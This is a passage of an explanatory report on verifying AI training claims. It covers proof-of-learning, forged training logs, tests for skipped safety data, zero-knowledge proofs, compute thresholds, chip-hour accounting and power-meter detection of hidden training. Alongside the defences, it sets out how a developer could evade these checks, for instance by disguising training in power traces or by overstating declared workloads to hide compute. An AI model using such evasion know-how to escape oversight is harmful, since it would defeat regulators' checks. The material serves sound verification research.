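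The ratios tend to rise with larger networks and harder images, so Chang and colleagues have some hope for commercial models. But they didn't test language models. Most trajectory-matching methods work on images, and billions of weights could make the computation very heavy. They want a strict proof that an implementation chooses correctly before anyone relies on it, because a wrong choice could have serious legal consequences. Their caution seems reasonable, since the lead in the closest case was 7%.

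Picking the best record suits a lawsuit between rival claimants. The court can compare their records, so it doesn't need to know what accuracy an honest record of the model should achieve. But a lone claimant automatically has the highest accuracy. Chang and colleagues set no minimum accuracy, and one would be hard to choose because the results depend so much on the network, the dataset and the number of artificial images. If the real trainer has gone bankrupt or lost its checkpoints, a thief who is the only claimant will win, or the better forger will win if there are two. A regulator who receives one record from one developer learns almost nothing from this rule.

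### Evidence besides the training history

The simplest addition is for trainers to commit to their data early and put the date on record, as Fang and colleagues recommend. Trainers could also publish a hash of each checkpoint when they save it. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the running example's 1,000 checkpoints would total 32 kilobytes. A thief who first gets the finished weights in June can't have published hashes of the intermediate checkpoints in March. An insider who copies checkpoints as they are saved might be able to publish their hashes too, and the dates are reliable only if the register that records them is.

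Another approach is to look for traces of the owner's data in the disputed model. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses the fact that image classifiers are usually more certain about images they trained on. It measures how much an image has to change before the disputed model gives a different answer, and compares the results for the owner's private training images with those for public images that the owner's model never saw. A statistical test, with a false-positive rate fixed in advance, then either identifies the model as stolen or is inconclusive.

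The test works by combining many weak signals. In a simplified mathematical model with 50,000 training examples, Maini and colleagues calculate that a guess about whether a single example was in the training data would be right only 52.6% of the time, while a test on the whole dataset would almost never be wrong. In experiments with real images, they needed fewer than 50 private examples to reach a false-positive rate of 1% under most kinds of theft. Ten were enough to identify a stolen model that the thief had trained further, and the test did not flag independently trained models. It was less effective on some models that had been trained only on answers from the owner's model.

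Maini and colleagues designed one version of the test for a neutral arbitrator, such as a court, with full access to both models. Another needs only the suspect model's answers, fewer than 30,000 for 100 examples, and often worked better. Both versions require the owner's data to be private. If most of the 15 trillion tokens came from public web pages, a competitor could have used the same pages innocently. Anyone who has the private data can also run the test, so a thief who took the dataset along with the weights would look like the owner unless the trainer had committed to the data earlier.

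Watermarks and behavioral fingerprints also rely on the model itself. To make a watermark, the owner must train the model before release to give unusual answers to secret inputs. Maini and colleagues note that this lowers accuracy and that thieves can sometimes weaken the mark. A behavioral fingerprint needs no special training, because the owner looks for inputs that the finished model already answers in a distinctive way.

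| Evidence | What it can show a court | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated commitment | The claimant had these exact files by that date | Whether the claimant created them or had already stolen them |
| Proof-of-learning | The repeated steps fit the declared data and settings within the tolerance | Whether the other steps are genuine, and whether someone found a cheap way to forge the log |
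| Trajectory matching | Which of the submitted records fits realistic data best | Whether any of them is genuine |
| Dataset inference | The suspect model learned from the claimant's private data, directly or indirectly, at a stated error rate | Who trained it, and whether the thief took the model or the data |
| Watermark or behavioral fingerprint | The suspect model shares unusual answers with the claimant's model | Which model came first, unless the claimant committed to the secret inputs before the dispute |

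In the dispute between the two companies, a dated commitment could matter more than any of the technical tests. Suppose one company published hashes of its data and checkpoints during the months of training, and the other published nothing until the model was public. The second company's record might match every training step that a verifier repeats, but the company would still have to explain how its rival had committed to the same final weights months earlier. If neither company published anything in time, the court would have to compare the two records using methods that their inventors tested only on image networks, most of them thousands of times smaller than the disputed model.

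## Checking that claimed training was really done

Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an education start-up that pays a company with more chips to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter language model on the start-up's data. The company can save money by stopping the training early. A weak model might make the start-up suspicious, but disappointing results can also have innocent causes, and the start-up doesn't have the hardware to repeat the training.

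Decentralized compute markets have the same problem, and their customers may not even know who the contractors are. In these markets, strangers rent out their machines for training and are paid through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Allen and colleagues observe that the industry has mostly shown that such training is possible and still needs to compare its costs with those of centralized providers. Verification adds to the costs of decentralized training.

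A developer may also falsely tell a regulator that it used required data, such as examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Skipping these examples may save little compute, but Choi and colleagues point out that a developer may not want its model to learn from them. A developer might also report work it never did to hide that its chips were training something else, which is a matter for compute accounting.

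### How many segments to repeat

The most direct check is to rerun segments of the declared training. Attacks on proof-of-learning have shown that a forger can exploit a predictable choice of segments, so the verifier should choose them at random, and only after the prover has committed to the whole transcript.

Suppose the prover fabricated a fraction f of the segments. A random pick hits a genuine segment with probability 1 − f, and k independent picks all hit genuine segments with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is therefore

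1 − (1 − f)^k

For a 95% chance, (1 − f)^k must be no more than 0.05, so k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

| Share of segments fabricated | Segments to repeat for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 37% | 7 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

When f is small, the verifier needs to repeat about 3/f segments. The formula allows the verifier to pick the same segment twice, which makes little difference if the run has many more segments than the verifier repeats. But if the run has 1,000 segments and only one is false, the formula gives about 3,000, while a verifier who never picks a segment twice needs to repeat only 950.

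The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run, so the verifier can save compute by dividing the run into more segments. With 1,000 segments, 59 checks take 5.9% of the original compute, and with 10,000 segments they take 0.59%. But the developer in the running example would then have to store 10,000 checkpoints, or about 7 petabytes.

If a developer skips 0.1% of the training it claims to have done, that matters little to a customer, but it can matter a lot to a regulator because that 0.1% might be all the safety training. Repeating randomly chosen segments of the training would probably miss the omission, but the regulator can look up where the required data should appear in the training transcript and repeat those segments. This is easy if the developer used the data in a separate stage at the end, and much harder if it mixed the data into the whole run.

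The formula assumes that repeating a fabricated segment always exposes it. If repetition exposes a fabricated segment only half the time, the verifier has to replace f with f/2 and needs 119 checks instead of 59. Repetition never exposes the fabricated segments in the forgeries that Fang and colleagues built to stay within a fixed tolerance, so no number of checks is enough to detect them.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If an honest segment has a 0.1% chance of failing a check, an honest run has about a 6% chance of failing at least one of 59 checks, and about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 3,000. A verifier who wants to find tiny omissions must therefore either use a comparison that almost never fails an honest segment or investigate each failure before accusing anyone.

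### Testing for skipped data

The cheaper test that Choi and colleagues run on every segment relies on a language model's brief improvement on text it has just seen, which they call memorization. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they define it as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

The verifier calculates how much M rises from the checkpoint before a segment to the checkpoint after it. The rise should be larger for text that the model trained on in that segment than for held-out text, which is similar material that the developer kept out of training.

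To estimate how much declared text the developer skipped, the verifier first finds a cutoff below which, say, the lowest 10% of held-out texts fall. Few of the texts that the model really trained on should fall below it. Skipped texts behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should. This gives an upper bound:

share skipped ≤ (share of declared texts below the cutoff) / (share of held-out texts below the cutoff)

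If 5% of the declared texts fall below the cutoff, the developer skipped at most about half of all the declared texts. The true share may be smaller, because the model may have trained on some texts below the cutoff but barely memorized them.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They simulated a developer who skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data, and tested only 1% of the training data in each segment. Over 20 random repetitions, the test consistently distinguished honest segments from those with even a small omission. The estimate can fall slightly below the true share skipped, so it is not a strict upper bound in practice.

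A verifier can use a high estimate to choose which segments to repeat. The estimate alone doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, but repeating those segments can confirm an omission. A low estimate is more useful by itself, since it limits how much the developer can have left out.

The tests add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run. For each segment, the verifier calculates losses on four samples, each equal to 1% of the segment's data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training update. In the running example, repeating 13 of the 1,000 segments would take about as much compute, but the tests check all 1,000, though less thoroughly. The 1.3% excludes the compute for any segments that the verifier then has to repeat.

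The estimate assumes that the developer skipped texts at random, which is not true of a developer who drops all the safety examples and keeps everything else. The verifier could apply the test to the safety examples alone and compare them with held-out safety examples, but Choi and colleagues tested omissions only from ordinary web text. The effect also fades near the end of training, when the updates get smaller, and developers often leave safety training until then. At the last checkpoints, the results for trained and untrained text overlapped closely in a model with 70 million parameters but were still clearly different in one with a billion, which is encouraging for commercial models.

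The protocol of Choi and colleagues can't verify safety training that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The protocol fixes the order of the data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the data don't exist until training is under way.

### Making cheating unprofitable

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol for compute markets that relies on deterrence. A protocol is incentive-secure if a prover can't increase its expected profit by cheating to save compute.

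Very few checks can make cheating unprofitable on average. Suppose the customer in the earlier $10 million example repeats only two random segments instead of 20. A contractor who skips half the work saves $5 million but has a 75% chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $7.5 million. If it skips 1%, it saves $100,000 and has an expected loss of $199,000. The expected loss exceeds the savings for any share short of the whole run, where the two are equal. However, a contractor who skips 1% still has a 98% chance of not being caught.

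Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result for a run of E epochs. If the prover puts down no deposit, the verifier repeats a number of epochs proportional to log E, so the extra compute is a fraction of order (log E)/E of the original. With a deposit about as large as the reward, a fixed number of epochs is enough, and the fraction is of order 1/E. For 200 epochs, these fractions would be 2.6% and 0.5% if the omitted constants were 1. A language model trained on its text only once has a single epoch, so the same approach would have to divide the run in some other way.

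The protocol assigns the random seeds to the prover and can build the prover's identity into them. A trick particular to open markets is to train a model beforehand, post the task under one name, and collect the reward under another. The assigned seeds stop this because the old training record won't match them.

Even with assigned seeds, a verifier still needs some tolerance, because different chips round differently when the seeds match. Zhao and colleagues say that assigned seeds remove the need for the tolerance that earlier forgers exploited, but they concede the rounding problem in a footnote and suggest high precision with a tolerance too small for any meaningful attack. Their proof doesn't settle the engineering question of whether honest runs on many kinds of hardware would stay within such a tolerance.

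Lazy verifiers are also a problem for markets. If nearly all provers are honest, a verifier can approve everything without looking and will almost always be right. Zhao and colleagues call this the verifier's dilemma and add a "capture-the-flag" protocol that gives verifiers a reason to keep checking even when nobody cheats.

Paying contractors for the accuracy of the finished model would avoid all this checking. But it's hard to know in advance how much computation a given accuracy will take, or whether anyone can reach it, so the customer might set a target that is impossible or far too easy.

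### Checking after a complaint

An optimistic protocol accepts the trainer's work unless someone challenges it. In the version by Srivastava and colleagues, a client who suspects the trainer asks an auditor to repeat the training. If the results differ, the trainer and auditor search their Merkle trees for the first disagreement. A judge then has to repeat only that part of the training, and can penalize either the trainer for cheating or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer who refuses to answer in time fails the audit.

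This means the judge needs little compute. In the running example, the judge would repeat one segment, or 0.1% of the run. The auditor has to repeat the whole run, so the method saves compute only if challenges are rare. If clients challenge one run in 20, auditing adds an average of 5% to the compute used for training.

The search works only if honest parties get exactly the same weights, so Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer record its rounding decisions. They calculate that if proof-of-learning compared weights at every step to get a low error rate, it would need more than 140 times as much storage.

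Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, avoid both the full repetition and the rounding records. Their protocol is for customers who send an existing model to an outside provider for further training:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the settings. Honest test runs on different GPUs establish how much rounding normally changes the gradients, and the customer publishes a limit based on the results.
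2. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and publishes fingerprints of the saved states.
3. A random number that nobody could have known earlier selects some of the intervals. A committee repeats them and compares the gradients at the end of each one with those calculated from the provider's weights.
4. If any interval fails, the provider loses its payment and some or all of its deposit.

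Su and colleagues compare gradients because some training methods cap or rescale an update, which can hide a deviation before it reaches the weights. They also look at the whole range of differences because a single total could hide a big change in a few places.

They tested the limit on language, image-recognition and image-generation models. In some attacks the provider reduced its computation, such as by dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient or calculating at lower precision than promised. The committee's test rejected every attacked interval and no honest ones. With a saved state at every step, the average differences for these shortcuts were about 700 to 2.4 million times the limit.

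A more careful attacker knew the limit and tried to stay below it while pushing the model toward chosen wrong answers. This attacker changed 86 of 100 selected answers in a 4-billion-parameter language model when there was no verification, and none under the OVIG limit. With a version of the memorization test by Choi and colleagues, the attacker again changed 86. This isn't surprising, because the attacker had trained on the declared data and only altered the updates. Su and colleagues also tested the memorization check alone, while the full protocol of Choi and colleagues repeats some training segments as well.

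Su and colleagues estimated the added computation and storage for a run of a million steps that trained about 25 million of the language model's parameters. The provider saves the training state every 2,000 steps, which gives 500 intervals, and five committee members each repeat 25 of them. The added computation is 14.3% of the original. Saving the state every 2,000 steps takes 46 gibibytes of storage, compared with about 91 tebibytes for saving it at every step. They estimate that the rounding records of Srivastava and colleagues would add 4.75 times as much computation and take about 1,149 times as much storage.

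The sampling formula applies here too. If 5% of the intervals are false, 25 checks find at least one with a probability of a little over 70%. Su and colleagues rely on the deposit to make up for the rest. Their condition for honest work to be the better choice is

(p − η) × (R + L) > savings + (1 − p) × V

Here p is the chance of catching a cheating provider, η is the chance of rejecting an honest one, R is the payment, and L is the part of the deposit a rejected provider loses. V is anything else the provider gains if the cheating succeeds.

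Suppose the payment is $10 million, p is 18% and η is 0.5%. A contractor who could save $100,000 by skipping work, and has nothing else to gain, would be better off being honest even without a deposit. But if a third party would pay $20 million for a model without its safety training, the customer would have to demand a deposit of about $84 million to make honesty the better choice.

Honest providers can also fail an audit. When Su and colleagues applied a limit based on math problems to training on general instructions, it rejected 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, an honest provider would fail about a quarter of audits with 25 intervals. The limits transferred much better between types of GPU, and the customer can avoid the problem by setting a new limit for each job. The protocol also requires an honest majority on the committee. It does not keep the data private in a dispute, so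 a company with confidential data would need another method.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would keep that company's data private. The contractor also couldn't rely on the verifier checking the wrong segments, because the proof covers every operation in the steps it describes. But producing the proof takes far longer than the training, because the prover has to translate each operation into equations and prove that the results satisfy them.

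*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several earlier systems. Garg and colleagues gave the first practical proofs in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model with about 1,000 parameters in this comparison. When Liang and colleagues ran that system on their own hardware, the commitment took about an hour and the proof another 10 minutes. ZKAudit and Kaizen, both from 2024, can prove updates to small image networks. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per update for a network with 10 million parameters, and Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images. At 15 minutes each, the 78,000 updates in the small image runs described earlier would take more than two years to prove.

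VeriLoRA, from 2026, handles much larger models by proving only a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Proving each update takes about 250 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a fine-tuning job of 1,000 updates would take about three days to prove, which some customers might accept. Pretraining takes far more updates, and each one changes all the weights.

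In Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to the finished weights, and the auditor then picks some text. The trainer proves what score the committed model gets on that text. The proof contains no training steps, so it is fast and takes the same time however long the training was.

| System | What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
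| Garg and colleagues | Training by a declared method on committed data | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment |
| ZKAudit | One update | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One update | 10 million | 15 minutes, plus 4 for the commitment |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning update to a small set of added weights | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds, plus 2 to 3 minutes for the commitment |
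| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus the commitment |

The times for zkLLMPoT are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof could take longer. Verification takes less than half a second.

A proof of a model's score can't show that a contractor did the training it was paid for. A contractor paid to train on 15 trillion tokens could reach the promised score with 10 trillion, or submit a stolen model, and the proof would still be valid. But some customers mainly care about the score. Someone who pays to adapt a model to medical text, for example, may not care how many training steps it took. Similarly, a regulator could ask for proof that a model refuses dangerous requests the developer hadn't seen beforehand, which may be more useful than proof that the developer trained on particular examples. If the law requires the training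 itself, however, a good score doesn't prove compliance.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose, but have not built, a system for verifying the pretraining of the largest models. It uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which can prove that a general program ran correctly. During training, the developer publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, and a device on the network independently records the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks a step and some of the numbers calculated in it. The developer repeats the step on its own GPUs, and the zkVM proves that the selected numbers are correct and match the fingerprints.

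The zkVM does far less work because it checks only a sample of the numbers. The proposal samples 4,605 numbers in each step it checks, so if 1% of the step's numbers are wrong, the chance of missing the error is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. The auditor also has to choose which steps to check, and would still need proofs for 59 steps to have a 95% chance of catching a developer who faked 5% of them.

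For a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add 2% to 10% to the developer's costs during training. Most of that comes from making the GPUs give exactly repeatable results, which they estimate would add 1.6% to 8.2%, based on a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. The estimate looks too low for some large runs, because one common way of splitting a model across GPUs would need new software to avoid a much bigger slowdown. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

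Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working demonstration would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. Kaizen has already done this for 10 million parameters, but it and other earlier systems prove a version of the training with simplified numbers. The claim therefore holds only if Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mean a proof for the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. They expect to have to redesign the protocol if the floating-point version runs into a fundamental obstacle.

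## Checking that no training compute was hidden

A regulator that enforces a compute threshold has to find work that nobody declared, so the tests in the previous section aren't enough.

### The thresholds

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. According to the Act's recitals, the total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model).

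California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The developer must count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same figure and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The declared run in the running example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3.7 × 10^24 below the EU threshold. Training on each token takes 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10^11 operations, so about 8.8 trillion undeclared tokens would bring the run up to the EU threshold. To cross the two American thresholds, the developer would have to hide about 223 trillion tokens, almost 15 times the number it declared.

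Developers can also cross a threshold through an honest mistake in calculating compute. If the usual estimate were as far off as it was for OPEN-1B, a developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have used about 1.04 × 10^25.

Governments mostly have to take the developer's word for how much compute it used in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the UK, and found that none of the three had an independent technical way to check reported compute or to confirm that developers had disclosed all the relevant training runs.

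### Where the extra compute could be

The developer might hide the 8.8 trillion tokens inside the declared run. If it spread them evenly over the 1,000 segments, each segment would contain 8.8 billion undeclared tokens on top of the declared 15 billion. A verifier who repeated any segment with only the declared text would probably get clearly different weights, so repeating a few segments would be enough. If the developer instead put all the extra text into a handful of segments, random checks might miss them, but the weights would move unusually far in those segments.

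The extra compute could also come before the declared run. The developer may have started from weights it had already trained. The verifier can guard against this by checking that the starting weights are random. Synthetic data is harder to account for. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters would need 4 × 10^24 FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens. If those tokens were part of the declared 15 trillion, the EU total would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The training transcript could be accurate and still omit this compute, because it begins with a finished dataset. The definition in SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data.

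Finally, the developer might have done a separate training run that it never declared, like the second model in another data center described earlier. No check of a true transcript can reveal this, because a developer that had trained only the declared model would hand over identical records. The regulator needs evidence from outside the records, most obviously from the chips.

### Compute accounting

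Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to show that a prohibited training run did not happen, partly by proving which runs did:

1. Software built into each data-center AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer has to match each snapshot to a transcript that would have produced it.
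3. Governments track chips through the supply chain so that a developer can't keep some of them away from inspectors.

A snapshot without a matching transcript would point to an undeclared run. If the hidden run used 5% of the chips and each of them saved a snapshot, inspecting 59 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those snapshots. The proposal depends on software that even government hackers can't disable, and Shavit presents it as a set of problems to solve rather than a finished system.

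*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into three parts: checking that declared workloads are accurate and follow the rules, that known data centers ran no other workloads, and that nobody has hidden data centers. A sensible cheat will attack the weakest part, so doing one part very well can't make up for neglecting another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips could withstand a determined state, so several of their proposals use separate devices that the verifier attaches to the servers.

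Compute accounting deals with the known data centers. In the simplest version, the verifier goes through these steps:

1. Measure how many hours each chip was active, for example with an electricity meter on the power supply of each server. Cameras and seals help to reveal tampering.
2. Check that the declared workloads took place, for example by repeating random parts of them.
3. Calculate how many operations those workloads needed, and convert them into chip-hours.
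4. Subtract the result from the measured chip-hours, and ask whether the remainder is large enough for a prohibited training run.

The conversion in the third step is

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload and hardware, and that developers commonly reach about 50% in training.

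Suppose the developer in the running example has 12,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. In a 30-day month they provide 8.64 million chip-hours. The meters show 0.64 million idle chip-hours and 8 million active ones. At 50% utilization, each chip performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. The declared training run therefore accounts for 3.5 million of the active chip-hours, and training on the 8.8 trillion hidden tokens would take another 2.1 million.

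| Millions of chip-hours | Honest developer | Developer hides training | Developer hides training and overstates customer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, according to the meters | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Declared training | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Declared answers to customers | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.5 (really 1.4) |
| Declared experiments | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unexplained | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Unexplained compute, in FLOP | 3.6 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 |

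The honest developer's gap is about a tenth of the EU margin of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The dishonest developer's gap is larger than the margin, so the regulator can't rule out that it crossed the threshold. But if 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP went unexplained every month, the total would pass the margin in the eleventh month, so the regulator has to keep a running total for as long as a hidden run could last.

The result also depends heavily on the utilization figure. If the developer reached 60% while the verifier assumed 50%, it could finish the declared run early and train on about 3 trillion hidden tokens without leaving a gap. If an honest developer managed only 40%, almost 0.9 million chip-hours would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high but achievable figure and helping honest developers reach it. They expect monitoring from outside the chips to be most useful where a fairly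 small amount of undeclared compute is not a serious concern.

Cloud companies could do a similar calculation for each customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests multiplying peak speed, utilization, active time and the number of chips, then checking the result against the hours on the customer's bill. A customer could stay below each company's limit by splitting its training among several of them, so the companies would need to share their figures.

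Other proposals replace the estimate of utilization with more direct records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. These processors could combine their records into a signed statement that training a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. They could also confirm that a particular set of chips had never trained a model above the threshold, though this would not rule out training on other chips. The hardware is years away. Ansari cites an estimate that metering inside the chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Some current chips already count their operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari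 considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks at network traffic instead. The verifier takes a dated fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data center, and the developer later has to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. This method doesn't cover undeclared hardware either.

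### Overstated work as cover

The last column of the table shows why a regulator worried about too much training also has to look for exaggerated declarations. This developer used 1.4 million chip-hours to answer customers but declared 3.5 million. The 2.1 million chip-hours it invented hide the extra training, so its balance looks exactly like the honest developer's.

Baker and colleagues describe several forms of this lie. A developer could claim to have done the same work more often than it did, report calculations that its chips never did, or report answers that it produced with less compute than running the model would take. They suggest checking for duplicates, inspecting the code and asking the developer to reproduce the model's intermediate results. Unused calculations hidden in the declared code are probably the hardest to find.

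The regulator therefore has to check both directions. For declared training, the tests from the previous section can show whether the developer skipped some of the work. For answers to customers, the regulator can repeat a random sample of requests with the declared model. This is easier than repeating training. Baker and colleagues think simple measures can make the results exactly repeatable, and Cankaya has already achieved this for most routines. Other uses may need their own tests, or just common sense. For example, Baker and colleagues would be suspicious of an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

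Accounting for chip-hours can also make transcripts harder to forge. As discussed earlier, a developer with prohibited data to hide may be willing to use three times the compute of an honest training run on a forgery. If almost every chip-hour is explained, the developer has too little unexplained chip time to do this. Baker and colleagues point out that this brings the problem closer to proof-of-learning, which only has to stop forgeries that take less compute than training. But the argument is partly circular, because the accounting relies on accurate declarations and the limit on forgery relies on the accounting, so a regulator would have to build confidence in both together.

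### What a power meter can rule out

All computation uses energy, so an electricity meter outside the developer's control might show how much computing took place without anyone examining the workloads. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests how well this would work against an operator who tries to defeat the meter.

They describe the power that a chip draws as

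power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data sit in memory and the chip's voltage. On an NVIDIA A100, a GPU released in 2020, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) across the formats and values that Kimpson and colleagues tried. The same amount of electricity can therefore power very different amounts of computing.

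The analysis assumes that the operator can't falsify the meter reading and that the declared work took place. The second assumption excludes the overstated workloads described above, so other tests have to establish it first.

Kimpson and colleagues then calculate β, the largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could have done in the declared number format. Two limits apply. The hidden work has to fit into the uncertainty about energy, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

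energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + overhead allowance

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per operation for that work. r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and γ is how much faster the chip runs in the hidden format. β is the smaller of the two limits.

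For declared work in a common 16-bit format, the measured range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Hidden work in an 8-bit integer format took as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation and could run twice as fast. Uncertainty about the overhead adds 0.26. The worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of capacity:

energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

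The meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work uses a faster format.

This is an upper limit, since a real operator may not be able to reach all the extremes at once. To get a lower limit, Kimpson and colleagues built runs with hidden work that used about as much energy as honest runs and would not have raised an alarm. The most work hidden in any of these runs was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case on this GPU is between 0.41 and 1.16.

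Further knowledge or assumptions bring the upper limit down. Each row in the table keeps the conditions above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes in addition to the power reading | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The declared work really used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy used by the declared work, from repeating it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two transformer blocks (parts of a language model) that the team measured | 0.071 |
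| The chip was already loaded and working, so its overhead can't have been that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The last figure, 0.071, is much better, but a regulator couldn't get it today. Repeating the declared work lowers the limit only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and nobody has a ready-to-use method for determining that. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. The 0.071 figure also depends on what the operator is doing in secret, which the verifier can't observe.

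If the A100 figures applied to every chip in the 12,000-chip example, a limit of 0.059 would allow about 1.8 × 10^24 hidden FLOP a month, or half the margin below the EU threshold, and a limit of 1.16 would allow 3.6 × 10^25, several times the threshold. It is unknown whether the figures apply to every chip. Kimpson and colleagues measured one GPU model with its built-in sensor instead of an outside meter, and they couldn't control the clock speed. They don't offer a limit for a whole data center, where the operator can also choose how to spread the work over the chips.

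Electrical measurements seem better at showing whether a chip is training at all. When many chips train a model together, their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm because they finish each step at the same time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings from whole data centers. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did nothing to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

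*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports similar success with real measurements of the current flowing into a GPU. The monitor first learned what idling and answering requests looked like, then raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 periods of training that the researchers had hidden among declared requests, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if every GPU in a 12,000-GPU cluster produced false alarms that often, the verifier would face about 33,000 a day. The method can also fail without warning if the operator trains a model while the monitor is learning what normal work looks like.

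A detector of this kind could help catch the developer in the last column of the accounting table, who claims that 2.1 million chip-hours of training were spent answering customers. It can't distinguish a declared training run on 15 trillion tokens from one on 24 trillion, since both are training.

### Chips that nobody has counted

All these methods require the verifier to know where the chips are. A perfect balance for 12,000 chips does not reveal another 1,000 in a building the regulator doesn't know about.

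Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would locate the chips first, then check whether enough unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Future chips could report their location by measuring how quickly they get replies from servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reply. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many smaller sites.

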